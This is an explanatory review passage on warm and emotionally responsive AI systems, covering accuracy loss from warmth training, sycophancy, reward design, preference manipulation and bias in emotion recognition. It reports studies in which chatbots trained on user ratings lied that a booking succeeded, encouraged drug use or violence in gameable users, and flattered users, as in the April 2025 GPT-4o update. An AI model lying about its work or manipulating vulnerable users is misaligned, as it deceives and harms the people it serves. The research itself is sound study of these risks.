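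Summaries of the study often mix percentage points with relative percentages. "7 points more errors" and "60% more errors" describe the same result. Increases from 5% to 10% and from 30% to 35% are both 5 points, but the first doubles the errors and the second raises them by only 17%. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was 60.3%.

The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is above the average in the main analysis. In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". But a model that falls from 80% to 50% correct has lost 30 points and is 37.5% less accurate.

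The paper and the press release also state that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. This figure is relative and corresponds roughly to the 11 points in the table. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint of the same study, reports a gap of 7.60 points when users stated no belief and 10.98 points when they stated a false one. Stating a false belief therefore added only 3.38 points, so most of the 11-point gap is not extra sycophancy.

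The preprint also gives results for each model. This table shows how many points of accuracy each one lost through warmth training:

| Model | No added context | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

All five models became less accurate when trained for warmth, but only three lost more accuracy when the user was sad. In GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the drop was smaller when the user was sad.

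Where sadness does affect accuracy, the model treats users unequally. The original Qwen-32b answered 82.7% of plain questions correctly and 81.6% of questions from sad users. After warmth training, the figures were 73.0% and 60.8%. A lonely resident who asks such a model about her tablets would get worse information than her cheerful neighbour, although nobody designed the model to treat them differently. The study didn't compare users by age, gender or origin.

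Some of the Llama models' loss of accuracy may come from how the researchers treated refusals. They left refusals out of the accuracy figures, except in the disinformation test, where a refusal counted as correct. The original Llama-70b refused 633 medical prompts and its warm version only 50. If the original tended to refuse the hardest questions, the warm version was scored on a harder set. This can't explain the large losses in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b, whose warm versions refused slightly more medical prompts than the originals. Fewer refusals could also harm a resident, since being told "Ask your doctor" is safer than being given a wrong dose.

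### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the warm models on broad knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and refusal of harmful requests. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So the training had not broadly erased knowledge or removed safeguards in the larger models. Response length didn't explain the errors either. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

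In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to be cold by fine-tuning them on the same conversations with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They were lower than the warm models' throughout, and significantly lower in 79% of conditions.

Ibrahim and colleagues explain in the preprint that they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes when it added the warmth, many would have remained in the cold replies, so such mistakes are unlikely to account for the difference. The comparison is less controlled for GPT-4o because its cold version needed a lower learning rate.

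The results of cold training rule out the conversations, or fine-tuning in general, as the full explanation for the warm models' lower accuracy. But the cold replies were also more direct, and Llama-70b became more accurate after training on them. Directness may improve accuracy or offset damage from the rest of the training. If so, the gap between the warm and cold models overstates the harm from warmth. A control model trained on ChatGPT's unaltered replies would have helped settle this.

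The researchers also instructed three of the original models to be warm instead of training them to be. This also tended to reduce accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. In the preprint's results for plain questions, the instructions lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy from 82.6% to 78.5% but raised Llama-70b's from 78.1% to 82.5%. A warm manner therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of producing warmth has the same effect.

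### A reply with a neutral control

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the neutral control. They took 15,870 conversations from ShareGPT, almost ten times as many as the original study, and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each. One version of each model learned from ChatGPT's original replies and another from warm rewrites. On the three tests of knowledge and truthfulness that both studies used, the average changes in accuracy were:

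| Test | After neutral replies (points) | After warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on neutral replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to "distribution shift", meaning that the training conversations differ from the test tasks. This result seriously challenges the claim that warmth itself causes the errors, at least in small models.

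The study by Shi and colleagues doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. Llama-8b, the only model of this size in the *Nature* study, was also the only one to lose general knowledge, so small models may be unusually easy to damage. Shi and colleagues didn't train cold versions, and distribution shift alone doesn't explain why cold and warm replies to the same conversations had such different effects in larger models. Their sycophancy test was also poorly suited to detecting an increase, because the untrained models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time. The obvious next experiment is to train the larger models on neutral, warm and cold replies.

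Shi and colleagues also tried a smaller training set whose questions resembled those in the tests. After training on warm replies to these questions, the models' average accuracy fell by about 1 point on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and didn't change on MedQA. Adding emotional statements to the TriviaQA questions lowered accuracy by 5 points and 1 point in the two warm models tested, and by 4 points in each untrained model. These results gave no clear sign that warmth training had made accuracy more sensitive to users' feelings.

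The MASK test measures honesty by checking whether a model keeps to what it believes when a prompt pressures it to assert something else. Even with the better-matched training set, training on warm replies still lowered the honesty score in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training on replies whose tone depended on the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support, changed the score by −8, +20 and −6 points. This suggests that training a chatbot to be warm about everything makes it less honest, and that better-matched questions don't prevent this.

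Shi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the PERM reward, including its bystander penalty. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. Although this was a single run, it suggests that the trade-off can also occur when a model is trained for empathy with a reward rather than with example replies.

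Instructions can limit the loss of accuracy from warmth, but with some loss of empathy. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, although the test required an exact match and may have marked reworded correct answers as wrong. When told to be warm only on emotional subjects, the model scored 74.6%, but its empathy score on the counselling questions was lower than with no warmth instruction.

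It is less clear how far these findings apply to chatbots in use, because the five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024 and companies may train their products in more elaborate ways. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 as a sign that the problem also occurs in practice, but note that messages combining distress with a factual question may be rare. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine frontier models and found that giving them information about the user increased their emotional alignment with the user, but the effect on their independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing.

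### A penalty for mirroring

A designer could try to keep a chatbot from merely echoing its user by subtracting something from its reward. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, proposed such a term in a preprint dated 1 April 2026. They worry that a chatbot that reflects a teenager's anxiety back makes the anxiety seem justified and deprives her of practice in managing it. Their reward is

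R = R_helpful − λ · max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

E(x) and E(y) are lists of numbers that represent the sentiment of the user's message and of the reply, and sim measures how similar they are, up to a maximum of 1. The threshold τ is 0.3 and the weight λ is 0.1. If the similarity is 0.8, the penalty is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. There is no penalty below 0.3, so this term doesn't reward the chatbot for being hostile to the user.

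Jiao and colleagues call these values a theoretical baseline, and they did not train a model with them. The penalty cannot exceed 0.07. If the helpfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and a soothing falsehood earns 0.1 more than the truth, the falsehood will still score higher after the penalty. A larger weight could reverse this, but it would also increase the penalty for every other reply that matches the user's mood.

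Some of those replies are good. If the grieving resident says she misses her husband terribly tonight, "I'm so sorry, today must be very hard" would probably lose points because its sentiment is close to hers, while "What a lovely evening for a cup of tea!" would not. The penalty could also miss sycophancy, because the formula compares tone, not claims. If a sad user says the Earth is flat, a chatbot can cheerfully agree without penalty.

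*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this side effect. The researchers changed the behaviour of Llama 2 7B, an older model, by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with a trait. Suppressing sycophancy lowered the model's sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but its warmth score also fell, from 61.5 to 26.5. When they added warmth at the same time and mathematically separated the two directions, warmth recovered to 43.0 and sycophancy was 51.5. Adding warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5, but it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

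Jiao and colleagues propose a classifier that estimates how agitated the user is. The chatbot would show ordinary warmth when the user is calm and switch to a "stoic" mode when the user is agitated. This would withdraw sympathy just when the user is most upset. They acknowledge that such a system could respond insensitively to real trauma, and they require it to put de-escalation first in a crisis. They also note that the ideals of stoicism and objectivity have roots in Western traditions. If users from one culture express grief more openly than others, the classifier would switch to stoic mode more often for them.

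Another part of the proposal addresses the problem more directly. A language model would judge replies by whether they separate feelings from facts. For example, the robot could tell the resident that it is sorry she feels abandoned and remind her that her daughter came on Sunday. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would work.

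A designer could also turn the measure of sycophancy into a penalty. During training, the chatbot would answer each question twice, once as asked and once with the user's false belief added. It would lose points if adding the belief changed its answer from correct to wrong, but not for expressing sympathy. This requires questions with known answers, such as whether two tablets can be taken together, and much of what a lonely resident wants to talk about has no known answer.

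## When the system changes the feelings it is rewarded for

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Unlike the warmth-trained models, which had learned their manner from example replies, this model was trained with a reward that included ratings from ChatGPT users.

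### The April 2025 update

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

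Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply overtakes the honest one when the ratings reach about 43% of the reward. OpenAI's posts don't include the real weights or results for a model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

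The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model that has learned to please raters will do well on such a trial even if it has other faults.

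Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the ratings looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction helps if people tire of flattery, but if months of flattery change what they want from a conversation, they may be satisfied in the long term too.

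### Goals that a relationship changes

Developers usually assume that a person's goals exist before she uses a system and stay the same while she uses it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails when people feel they have a relationship with a chatbot. Training requires specifying what someone wants and a signal of whether she got it. A relationship can change both, because she may come to want different things and may rate the system more highly because she is fond of it. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning a system with human goals while taking into account how the person and the system influence each other.

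Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues also describe "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions. This gains the system longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. For example, chatbots on the companion app Replika have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. Training can produce such behaviour even if nobody intended it.

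The ten people who voted on the robot's night round disagreed with one another. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues point to three conflicts that can arise within a single person:

- **Present and future selves.** The resident may like the robot to button her cardigan every morning, but she could lose the ability to do it herself.
- **The self and the system.** After a year of the robot's suggestions, she may love the radio programmes it chose. It is hard to tell how far this taste is her own.
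- **Company from AI and from people.** The robot never tires of her stories, whereas her neighbours do. If she always takes the easier company, she may get out of practice at compromising with people.

They connect these conflicts to psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging). This helps a designer see which needs are affected, but it doesn't determine how much present comfort to give up for future competence.

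### The earlier self and the later self

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. They add a variable, θ, for a person's "cognitive state", which includes any beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect her evaluations. Her reward function is then R_θ(s, a, s′). The system's action can change θ as well as the rest of the world, with probability

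T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Aliman and Kester's Uₓ(s, a, s′) allows two people to judge the same event differently. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the same person can judge an event differently at two times, and the system can influence which of these judgments it will receive.

Suppose the resident normally spends her evenings in the common room. The robot can leave her to it or persuade her to stay in her room and talk. An evening of talking leaves her attached to the robot the next day, while an evening in the common room makes her sociable again. When sociable, she scores the common room at +2 and the robot's company at −4. When attached, she scores them at −3 and +6. She starts out sociable, and the totals for three evenings are:

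| Who does the scoring | Common room every evening | Robot's company every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier, sociable self | +6 | −12 |
| Her later, attached self | −9 | +18 |
| Whichever self she is each evening | +6 | +8 |

The robot should leave her alone if her earlier self's scores are used, and keep her in her room if her later self's scores are used. The rule in the last row also favours the robot's company, since one evening at −4 leads to two at +6, although it looks like a fair compromise because the person living through each evening judges it.

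Over two evenings, the same rule would favour the common room by 4 to 2. Looking further ahead can therefore make influence worthwhile, which is a problem for OpenAI's promise to focus on long-term satisfaction. But it can also discourage influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system gains clicks at first by showing people clickbait, but then loses their trust. Only a system that looks far enough ahead will take this loss into account.

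A designer could also let the resident score everything at the end. This rewards influence even more, because after one evening with the robot she would score that evening +6, compared with +2 for an evening in the common room. Carroll and colleagues consider this similar to the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, since people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

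If the resident were already attached to the robot when its designers first asked what she wanted, it would be a mistake to score outcomes only by her initial preferences, although that seems safer. The robot would then try to keep her attached, even if she later wanted other company. Asking her again might not help, because she might sincerely repeat that she wants the robot. Regular updates to a system's goal function could preserve its influence in the same way.

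A person can also initially want something that they will later hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but being one would make him miserable. A system that followed his initial wishes would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one.

Even when the state includes θ, the designer must still decide which self should do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, under which a policy is "unambiguously desirable" only if every self rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The robot's plan to keep the resident in her room fails, because her sociable self prefers the common room by 18 points. Among the policies that pass, the designer then looks for one where no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another.

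Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes this test. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. Their examples are simple and assume that the system knows every self's rewards exactly, so they show how an objective can fail but not how often it would. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define, because if the robot is a resident's only visitor at night, its absence may change her feelings too.

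### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had language models play the users. In each round, they collected conversations with especially high or low ratings and trained the chatbot to produce more like the high-rated ones and fewer like the low-rated ones. The next round used the newly trained chatbot.

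Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user really wanted to travel. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it.

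Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The background text portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while treating everyone else appropriately. The result also held when the text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

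An emotional reward can cause discrimination in this way. The chatbot could get more reward by treating dependent people worse, even though no designer told it to. In a nursing home, many of the most dependent residents would have dementia, so dependence could be a proxy for disability. An overall average would barely reveal the problem, because 98% of users could still be getting good replies.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying to the subtler tactic of discouraging the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the harmful training.

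Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such people, but not how common they are. They found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old by current standards, and no real users took part.

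### Trials with people

To find out whether chatbots change what people want, researchers need to follow real users over time. In a trial by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The trial measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately so researchers could examine how each relates to loneliness. This is useful because a chatbot might make someone both less lonely and more dependent. Lonely people may also seek out chatbots, so a correlation between heavy use and loneliness wouldn't show which caused the other.

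In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a later trial that varied the chatbot's behaviour directly. They shifted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1). The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and disclosed more about "themselves" over time.

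The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed British politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and the health effects are in standard deviations (SD).

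| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
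| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Each row suggests a different objective function. A reward based on ratings of the first session or on people's wish to come back would strongly favour relationship-seeking. One based on the moment-to-moment valence that Aliman and Kester propose to measure would favour it slightly. A reward based on health after a month would give a designer no reason to choose it.

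Kirk, Davidson and colleagues interpret these results as a separation between liking and wanting. Over the month, participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging but felt sadder at the end of conversations. They also felt less understood, so their growing attachment didn't come with a deepening relationship. However, sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so the trend might have been weaker in a study with no fixed end date.

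Overall, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. The researchers estimate that relationship-seeking produced one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The first figure is a difference of about 4 percentage points, so the pattern must also have been common with the colder versions. This pattern describes the direction of change over a month and isn't a diagnosis of addiction.

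Emotional conversations also led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation with the chatbot, people who discussed politics for a month improved, while those who discussed emotions stayed about the same. This suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies.

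Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate strength of about +0.5, and the strongest version put people off. Training a chatbot for engagement could therefore lead to the strength that also creates the most attachment, and users' distaste for excessive warmth would not protect them. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at +0.28.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues fixed each version's behaviour in advance instead of training it on participants' reactions. Their trial therefore shows how a chatbot can change what people want, but not how ratings can change a chatbot, which Williams and colleagues showed in a simulation. The GPT-4o update involved both real users and a reward based on their ratings, but it lasted only days, and OpenAI published no measurements of how it affected users' feelings.

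### Help and manipulation

A system that never changed anyone's feelings would be a poor teacher or therapist. People go to therapy to become less afraid, and a good teacher can make a bored pupil curious. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of some systems, and they use two stories to show why such influence is hard to define.

In the first story, a system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories until he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. In the second, an AI trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She dislikes the nudges at first but welcomes them once she has more energy. Both stories have exactly the same rewards and transitions. Similarly, if the robot persuades the resident to join an evening exercise class instead of staying in her room, its influence looks helpful, even though every number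 in the example can remain the same.

A function can't distinguish help from manipulation using these numbers alone, but it might do so if it also had information about whether the person asked for the change. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a system could use evidence and sound arguments to support someone's long-term goals if that person wants it to. For example, the resident might ask the robot on Monday to encourage her to exercise even when she is tired. If she refuses on Thursday, the robot could remind her of that request, then accept her answer if she still refuses.

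How the robot persuades her also matters. If it explains that exercise reduces the risk of falling, she can ask her doctor whether this is true. But telling her that it will be lonely unless she goes exploits her attachment to it, even if the class does her good.

Another test is whether she would approve of the influence if she understood it. This would catch tactics that work only while they are hidden, but a changed person may approve of whatever changed her. The home could therefore ask her before the programme starts as well as afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that a reward function can evaluate changes in preferences. The function could then represent the wish of a withdrawn resident who doesn't enjoy company now but would like to become someone who does.

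The home should also look for benefits outside the conversation, such as steadier walking or more visits with friends. Successful therapy often makes the therapist less necessary, but a reward for engagement would penalise a chatbot when its user no longer needed it. Checking for outside benefits is especially important because participants in Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' study felt better briefly but had no lasting gain in health.

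These tests are hardest to apply to a resident with advanced dementia, who may be unable to request a change in advance or judge it afterwards. The home could follow wishes she recorded years ago, but then an earlier self would overrule the person who now has to live with the decision. The home could also ask relatives and staff, although they may prefer whatever makes her easier to look after.

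## Emotion recognition that errs more for some groups

If a resident with dementia can't tell a robot how she feels, the robot may have to use emotion recognition software to infer her feelings from her face, voice or words. This software makes mistakes about everyone, but several audits have found that its mistakes are more frequent or more damaging for some groups. These audits tested the software by itself, not robots or chatbots that learn from its readings.

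### Faces and race

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared how two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, rated emotions in photographs of professional basketball players. The photographs were official portraits of 400 NBA players, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. On average, Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as White faces, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous, Rhue reported in The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*.

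Face++ still showed the difference when players smiled equally. Microsoft's service showed it when expressions were ambiguous, but it disappeared as smiles widened, so a Black player could avoid the bias by smiling broadly. In an interview with the Smith Brain Trust (2022), Rhue connected her findings to research suggesting that African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotion to seem as positive as others.

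Rhue's study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested two products from 2018 on one unusual group of men. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, covered more groups. They ran two face models on FairFace, a collection of photographs in which observers had labelled each person's race, and examined a sample of 2,650 readings. Many of the people whom the models had read as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted were smiling or had neutral faces:

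| Observed race | Smiling (% of negative readings) | Neutral (% of negative readings) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4 | 32.7 | 56.1 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 42.7 | 72.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| East Asian | 35.6 | 47.8 | 83.4 |
| Black | 33.0 | 51.2 | 84.2 |
| Indian | 35.2 | 53.9 | 89.1 |

Each group's percentages for smiling and neutral faces differed significantly from those for White people, except the one for smiling Latino people.

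These figures don't measure the chance that the software will misread a smiling person. Suppose it reads 5% of smiling faces and 25% of other faces as negative, whatever the person's race. If 600 of 1,000 people in one group are smiling, 30 of the group's 130 negative readings are of smiling people, or 23%. If 700 of 1,000 are smiling in another group, the figure is 35 of 110, or 32%. A difference in how often groups smile in photographs could therefore produce a gap like the one between White and Black people, even if the software's error rates were the same for both.

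If a robot's reward fell by one point for every negative reading, 84% of the points it lost on Black faces in this sample would come from people who were smiling or showing no emotion.

### Multimodal language models

Newer systems often use multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 2,100 descriptions of events, such as a friend spreading rumours, and asked which emotion a person would mainly feel. When the prompt named the person's race, the models answered "anger" for the same events about 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people.

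The differences were smaller when the prompt included a photograph of a neutral face and didn't mention race. The models could identify race from these photographs 77% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so they apparently relied on it less when the prompt didn't state it. Because this experiment tested guesses about what someone would feel rather than the reading of expressions, it is most relevant to simulated users like those in RLVER, whose feelings a language model also infers from a story.

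Asking a model to speak for a group can also reduce its accuracy. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 recognised emotions less accurately when simulating people from underrepresented groups. This is a problem for Varshney's proposal that models answer moral questions as members of a community.

Differences between groups in how accurately models read faces may be smaller in more capable models. In the unpublished draft *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, Tae, Park and Choi (2026) tested five models on 1,440 artificial faces of Black, White and Korean people. Accuracy differed between races by 3.9 percentage points in the two commercial models and, in one version of the draft, by 9.4 to 17.1 points in the three small open ones. One of the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, may have had an advantage because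 a related Google model created the expressions. Tae and colleagues also cite a test in which ChatGPT-4o performed consistently across White, Black and Korean faces. A home that wants to use such a model would need to test that particular model, on its own residents' faces if possible.

### Dialect, sex and age

Emotion recognition software can also make errors on written text. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets from Los Angeles in General American English with tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar. The researchers collected human labels for 875 tweets, and only African American speakers of AAVE labeled the tweets with many features of that dialect.

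SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the non-angry tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), compared with 25% of those in General American English. GPT-4o-mini falsely detected anger 2.8 times as often in AAVE and missed joy four times as often. This may be because outsiders misunderstand playful language such as "You're a fool", which is often banter among African Americans.

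The size of these gaps is uncertain because one or two people usually judged each AAVE tweet, while a larger, mixed group judged the others. The tweets also date from 2010 to 2014. But all four of the better-performing models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in AAVE, so the problem isn't limited to SpanEmo.

For speech, *CO-VADA* (2025) reports a gap of 0.278 between the sexes in the true-positive rate, the share of real cases of an emotion that the software detects. Altering the voices in the training data reduced the gap to 0.233 without lowering overall performance. But the gap for happiness hardly changed, from 0.379 to 0.374, so a reward that counts happy voices would still be unequal between the sexes. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) also found signs of gender bias in two other speech models, HuBERT and WavLM.

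The evidence on age is less direct. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines a huge public collection of captioned images and finds that older people are associated with anger and disgust, and underrepresented in pictures of fear, sadness and surprise. A model trained on these pictures might learn to mistake an old woman's fear for anger. But these findings are associations in the data rather than measured errors, and the emotion labels seem to come from classifiers that may themselves misread older faces.

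### Disability

Some disabilities change the facial expressions the software reads. The review *Motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease* describes how the disease makes spontaneous expressions weaker and shorter, and smiles smaller and slower. A person with Parkinson's may therefore be as pleased as someone without the disease but show it much less.

Emotion recognition may be harder with autistic people because their expressions are less distinct. *Mismatching Expressions* describes muscle recordings suggesting that their expressions of different emotions overlap more, although it finds the overall evidence unclear. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* reports that models that read emotion from faces had limited accuracy with autistic children and did much better on datasets of adult faces. This comparison can't separate the effect of autism from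 that of age.

Software can also depend on details that have little to do with emotion. *Reading Smiles* (2025) reports that ten models that process images and text all did worse when a person's teeth weren't visible. The tests didn't compare groups of people, but the result suggests a problem for a night robot, because many residents take out their dentures before bed.

### From misreading to unequal care

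Two kinds of error have different effects once the reading becomes a reward. Suppose v is how good or bad a person really feels and the software reports

m = α + βv

The offset α moves all of her readings up or down by the same amount. The sensitivity β stretches or shrinks them. An accurate reading has α = 0 and β = 1.

An offset cancels out when the robot compares two actions toward the same person. Suppose a gentle visit is worth 0.5 to a resident and a brisk one 0.1, and the software reads her 0.3 too low. The readings are 0.2 and −0.2, so the gentle visit still scores 0.4 higher. But the offset can change the robot's choice if one option produces no reading. If the robot gets 0 for staying away and only has time for a brisk visit, it will stay away, even though she would have been glad of the visit.

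Reduced sensitivity to one group's moods can change which person the robot chooses to help. Suppose the robot has ten spare minutes, which would improve the mood of a resident in group B by 0.20 or that of a resident in group A by 0.15. If β is 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the robot compares 0.15 with 0.10 and goes to the resident in group A. It will do so every night, since it can't detect the mistake from its readings. The resident in group B loses the extra attention whenever β for her group is less than three quarters (0.15/0.20) of β for group A.

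B can also get worse care when nobody is competing with her. If a gentle visit improves her mood by 0.20 and the reward subtracts 0.12 for the extra time, the visit is worth making. But if the robot reads the improvement as 0.10, it would score the visit as a net loss. The robot would also learn her preferences more slowly, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. In the earlier example of learning from smiles, it would need about 3,200 visits of each kind instead of 800.

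Audits usually report false alarms instead of β, but false alarms also reduce sensitivity. Suppose a chatbot loses a point whenever SpanEmo detects anger, and SpanEmo detects real anger 80% of the time in both dialects, which is close to its average for all emotions. Calming an angry speaker of General American English lowers the chance of a penalty from 80% to 25%, but calming an angry AAVE speaker lowers it only to 60%. The expected gain is 0.55 points for the General American English speaker and 0.20 for the AAVE speaker, so the chatbot has much less incentive to learn how to calm AAVE speakers.

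The designers could truthfully say that their formula gives everyone's feelings the same weight and contains no information about race or disability. Average readings might not reveal the problem either, because low sensitivity makes misery look milder. For the same reason, Kingsford's proposal to count misery more heavily does little for a resident whose misery barely registers in the readings.

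### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the Act's warning that the expression of emotions varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person.

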